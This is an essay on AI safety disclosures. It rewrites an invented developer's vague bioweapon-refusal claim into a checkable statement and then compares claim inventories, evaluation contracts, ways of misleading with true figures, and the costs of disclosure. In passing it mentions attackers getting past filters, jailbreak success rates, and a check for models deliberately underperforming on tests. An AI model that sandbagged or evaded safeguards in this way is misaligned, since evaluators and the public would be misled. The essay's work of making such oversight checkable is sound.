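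Even a complete document can be hard to use for a reader who has only an hour. Policy staff told Reuel and colleagues that they have little time to piece together technical details, so the researchers built two views of the same records. One gives specialists a list of the missing settings, and the other gives regulators a single sentence: "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

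## A safety statement rewritten so that outsiders can check it

A developer can fit most of the details that system cards leave out into a few paragraphs. Take an invented but typical sentence:

> In extensive testing, the model almost never gave dangerous help.

Real summaries often read like this. Anthropic wrote in its July 2026 summary for Claude Opus 5 that the model "maintained high harmless response rates on single-turn harmful requests". System cards usually give some figures in later chapters, but suppose the developer in our example published only its "almost never" sentence. An outsider couldn't show it to be false, because nobody knows how many failures would be too many for "almost never". The example developer, its models and all their results below are invented.

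### Adding one element at a time

The developer starts with the counts.

> We gave the model 400 prompts, five times each. Of its 2,000 responses, 14 gave dangerous help. These came from 9 prompts.

A reader can now calculate that 0.7% of responses failed and that 2.25% of prompts produced at least one failure. The 95% interval for the share of prompts is about 1% to 4%. The nine prompts that failed did so in 14 of 45 responses, so someone who sent one of them would get dangerous help about one time in three.

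Next come the model version and its safeguards.

> We tested Model B, as released on October 26, through the API with its production filters on. Each prompt was a single request in English.

With the rewritten statement, a researcher can send similar requests to the same model in the same setup. A customer in Brazil can see that the developer didn't test Portuguese, and someone worried about attackers who get past the filters can see that this test didn't cover them. Stating these limits takes little space. In its August 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.1, for example, Anthropic said in one sentence that it had run these tests only in English.

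The scoring rule takes a little longer.

> A response failed if it gave a specific step towards making a biological weapon that isn't in standard textbooks. Two biologists scored every response and agreed on 1,990 (kappa 0.66). A third decided the other ten and counted four as failures.

Outsiders can now apply the same rule to responses they collect themselves and see how much the result depends on judgement. The third biologist added four failures to make 14, so the first two must have agreed on ten. Counting all ten disputed responses as failures would raise the total to 20 (1%), and counting none of them would lower it to 10 (0.5%).

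Then the developer adds a comparator.

> In the same test, the previous model, Model A, failed 26 times, on 15 prompts.

Readers can now ask whether Model B is an improvement. It failed on 40% fewer prompts, but two equally safe models with independent failures would differ by six or more prompts on this test about a quarter of the time. The words "in the same test" are important because tests can change. In its June 2026 summary for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic called the model's performance "comparable to that of Claude Sonnet 4.6" and mentioned that it had updated its multi-turn tests. That comparison is valid only if both models were run on the updated version.

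So far, readers know how the model did but not what result would have stopped its release.

> On October 1, before testing, we filed a commitment with Reviewer C, an outside body, not to release Model B if more than 12 prompts produced a failure.

Nine is within the limit of 12, so the developer appears to have kept its promise. A reader who thinks the limit was too lax can also object to that exact number.

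The developer now has to admit something awkward.

> On October 12, after seeing early results, we stopped counting steps found in standard textbooks. Under the original definition, Model B failed 22 times, on 13 prompts, which exceeds the limit. Model A failed 37 times, on 20 prompts.

Model B met the limit only because the developer changed the definition partway through the test. Everything the developer had published up to this point was accurate but would still have misled readers. The change may be sensible, since textbooks are available to anyone, and readers can now judge that. They can also see that the definition hardly affects the comparison between the models. Model B failed on 35% fewer prompts than Model A under the old definition and 40% fewer under the new one.

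Some prompts are missing from the results too.

> We wrote 410 prompts and dropped ten. Seven were duplicates, and a software fault destroyed the responses to three.

A reader can now check that the three lost prompts could not have changed the verdict under the new definition. Even if all three had produced failures, the total would be 12, which is still within the limit.

The failures themselves come next.

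> The appendix contains five of the 14 failures, chosen by public lottery, with dangerous details removed.

Readers can now get some idea of how bad the failures were. If seven of the 14 were severe, a random sample of five would include at least one severe failure 99% of the time. If only two were severe, the sample would miss both about 40% of the time.

It matters that the developer drew this sample from the failures rather than from all responses. Under the EU code of practice, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers should give regulators at least five random inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, along with any that are particularly informative about a risk. Five random responses from Model B's test would contain no failures about 97% of the time.

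Finally, the developer has to deal with what it can't publish.

> Reviewer C, which we chose and paid, read every prompt and every saved response and confirmed all counts. It did not choose the prompts or rerun the test.

The public no longer has to rely only on the developer's word for the counts, and knows which parts of the work nobody outside checked. Too few disclosures include the clause about who chose and paid the reviewer. Staufer and colleagues gave evaluation reports an average of 0.15 out of 2 for openness about this.

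### The finished statement

Put together, the statement comes to about 230 words.

> *Invented example*
>
> In October 2026 we tested Model B, as released on October 26, through the API with production filters on. We sent 400 single-message English prompts asking for help with biological weapons, five times each. Of the 2,000 responses, 14 (0.7%) failed, from 9 prompts (2.25%). A response failed if it gave a specific step towards a weapon that standard textbooks don't give. Two biologists agreed on 1,990 responses (kappa 0.66), and a third settled the other ten, counting four as failures. In the same test, the previous model, Model A, failed 26 times, on 15 prompts. On October 1, before testing, we filed a commitment with Reviewer C not to release Model B if more than 12 prompts produced a failure. On October 12, after seeing early results, we stopped counting steps found in standard textbooks.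 Under the original definition, Model B failed 22 times, on 13 prompts, which exceeds the limit, and Model A failed 37 times, on 20. We think the new definition better reflects the danger, and released Model B on that basis. We wrote 410 prompts and dropped ten, seven because they were duplicates and three because a software fault destroyed their responses. The appendix contains five of the 14 failures, chosen by public lottery, with dangerous details removed. Reviewer C, which we chose and paid, read every prompt and every saved response and confirmed all counts. It did not choose the prompts or rerun the test.

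The rewritten statement lets a reader who disagrees with the release say exactly why. It is much less flattering than the original sentence, and a company's lawyers would probably object to the fourth paragraph.

### A claim inventory

A system card makes many claims, and a claim inventory lists them in a table so that readers can find the evidence for each. Vishwarupe and colleagues would require an inventory in every NeurIPS paper that makes safety claims about leading models. Authors would state each claim's scope, the material needed to evaluate it, its disclosure tier and any uncertainty caused by limited access or changes to the model. The version below replaces the tier with a description of who can see the evidence, and adds a column for what would refute the claim.

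| Claim | Scope | Evidence | Who can see it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model B gave dangerous help in 14 of 2,000 responses | Released version, filters on, single English requests through the API | 400 prompts, 2,000 responses and the biologists' scores | Reviewer C sees everything; the public sees the counts and five edited failures | A recount under the same rule that gives a different total |
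| Model B is safe enough to offer through the API | All API customers | The result above and the limit of 12 prompts | Everyone can see the limit and the results under both definitions | More than 12 failing prompts, or a common attack that gets past the filters |

The claim in the second row covers all API customers, but the evidence covers only single requests in English, so the developer should either run more tests or narrow the claim. Under the original definition, 13 prompts also count as failures, which would already refute the claim, so the developer has to argue openly that the new definition is the right one.

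Vishwarupe and colleagues' inventory for their invented Frontier-7B paper includes the claim that training "reduces refusal-rate" from 71% to 94%. The verb is obviously a slip, and readers can catch it because the figures are beside it. If the claim had been only that training improved safety, nobody could have noticed a mistake.

The example also shows why scope has to include uncertainty. The invented panel accepts the paper's main claim, but notes that the AI grader disagreed with most human graders on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample, and that the paper's comparison of the result with its threshold didn't account for this. An 8% error rate on Model B's test would put 160 of the 2,000 responses in doubt, more than ten times the number of failures.

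The EU code requires something like the last column. Developers must describe the foreseeable conditions under which their case for accepting a model's risks would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, they must update their report and record what changed. This makes the column useful after release, at least to regulators.

### How an evaluation contract differs

Lin and colleagues propose a related tool, the evaluation contract. It sets out the assumptions that must hold before anyone uses data from deployed systems to compare them. Each of its five requirements corresponds to a way that comparisons go wrong.

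| What the contract must specify | The question for Model B |
|---|---|
| The capability | Does refusing these prompts show that the model wouldn't help someone build a weapon? |
| Exposure | How many chances did the model have to fail? |
| The domain | Which users, languages and products does the claim cover? |
| How failures enter the data | Who or what detects a failure, and how do they classify it? |
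| Governance | Who has the data, who chose the comparator, and how independent is the reviewer? |

The inventory has room for the answers to the last four questions but no obvious place for the first, so a developer could fill in every column without explaining why its prompts are a good measure of danger. The inventory also has a column for what would refute a claim, and the contract has no equivalent.

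The two tools are also used at different stages. A developer fills in an inventory once it has claims to publish. Lin and colleagues want evaluators to decide what they need to show, then work out what data that requires. They argue that developers should do this before deployment, because a company that didn't record how people used its system may be unable to reconstruct that use later. If this developer never counted Model A's requests, for example, it couldn't compare the two models' failure rates in ordinary use.

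Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their contract is still conceptual. They developed it from driving data and leave open how well it transfers to other fields. It has no form to fill in, so a developer could reasonably use the contract's questions to plan its tests and the inventory to publish the results.

### How to mislead without lying

Suppose the company wants to make Model B look safer than it is, but won't print anything false. For each element, the table gives one misleading statement that the element would prevent and one that it would still allow.

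| Element | Blocked | Still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Counts | "Almost never", based on 20 prompts | "14 failures in 2,000 responses", on prompts that nearly any model refuses |
| Version and safeguards | "Our model refused", about a more cautious version that nobody can use | "Safe with filters on", when attackers easily get past the filters |
| Scoring rule and agreement | "No failures found", by a grader that passes everything | "No complete instructions", when the model gave nine steps out of ten |
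| Comparator | "Safer than ever", when the old model took a harder test | "Safer than Model A", when Model A was unusually unsafe |
| Threshold fixed beforehand | "Within our limits", when the company set them afterwards | "Within our limits", when no plausible model would exceed them |
| Changed definition | "Failures are down", because the company counts fewer things | "We haven't changed our definition", which was too narrow from the start |
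| Dropped prompts | "Passed every prompt", after deleting the ones it failed | "We dropped none", when staff removed the hard ones from an earlier draft |
| Random sample of failures | "Typical failures", about the three mildest | "Five failures drawn at random", when the lottery happened to miss the worst |
| Attestation | "Experts reviewed our test", when they saw only a summary | "A reviewer confirmed our counts", from a badly designed test |

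The company's best option is probably the first in the right-hand column, a complete report of an unrepresentative test. Suppose 360 of the 400 prompts were crude requests that nearly every model refuses, and all nine failing prompts were among the other 40. The failure rate on the prompts that matter would be 22.5%, but every figure in the finished statement would still be correct.

Real results could mislead in a similar way. The 63% success rate for attackers with 100 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 came from coding environments. VentureBeat reports that attackers never succeeded in tests of computer use with extended thinking. Anthropic disclosed both results. A company that ran only the computer-use tests could have described them fully and still led programmers to dangerously underestimate the risk in coding environments.

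As a better comparator, the developer could give the same prompts to a version of Model B without refusal training. If that version gave dangerous help on only 40 of the 400 prompts, readers would know that the other 360 couldn't distinguish a safe model from an unsafe one.

A high rate of agreement between graders can also mislead. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, point out that an AI judge that approves every answer produces a perfect score, however bad the answers are. Used on Model B, such a judge would agree with the biologists on 1,986 of 2,000 responses, or 99.3%. The company could truthfully report that figure even though the judge would miss every failure and its kappa would be zero.

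Even with all these elements, the company can still put the finished statement on page 140 and "almost never gave dangerous help" in the press release. It could partly fix this by numbering the rows of the claim inventory and putting the row number after every safety claim in a summary or announcement. Journalists could then look up what "almost never" refers to, and a claim without a number would be easy to spot.

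### What each element costs

The counts, the model version, the safeguards, the dropped prompts and the dates of any changes are the easiest elements to disclose, because the developer already has this information and only has to write it down. When McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for STREAM, they found that many of its criteria took only a few sentences. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that a full claim inventory might take several hours. Setting a threshold beforehand takes little staff time, though it can be expensive if the model fails.

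Grading takes much more work. In one of McCaslin and colleagues' invented examples, experts spend an average of eight minutes on each question. At that pace, two biologists would need a combined 530 hours or so to score Model B's responses, and the same amount of time to score Model A's.

An autograder is far cheaper, but someone still has to measure its errors. Lee and colleagues consider one that wrongly accepts 30% of bad answers and rejects 10% of good ones. In one of their cases, about 200 human-checked examples bring the margin of error below five percentage points either way. A five-point margin is far too wide for a failure rate near 1%. Adding known failures to the checked examples doesn't bias their correction for the autograder's errors.

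Another option is to have an AI read everything and people read only what it flags. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's description of such a check. Anthropic drew 1,000 random transcripts from its dangerous capability tests, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade them for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming, and had a researcher review the ones it flagged. This saves a lot of time but can miss failures the AI doesn't flag. If the biologists read 200 of Model B's unflagged responses and found nothing wrong, there could still be as many as about 30 missed failures by the rule of three, twice the number the developer reported.

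The attestation is the element that most clearly needs outside access. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate 40 to 60 hours of work per paper for their proposed panel of five to seven people. The reviewers need the prompts, responses and scores. They also need to run Model B themselves, with the same safeguards, to confirm that the responses came from it.

Reviewers with that access could also check whether the test was representative by reading all 400 prompts, sorting them by difficulty, and sending Model B a few dozen harder prompts of their own.
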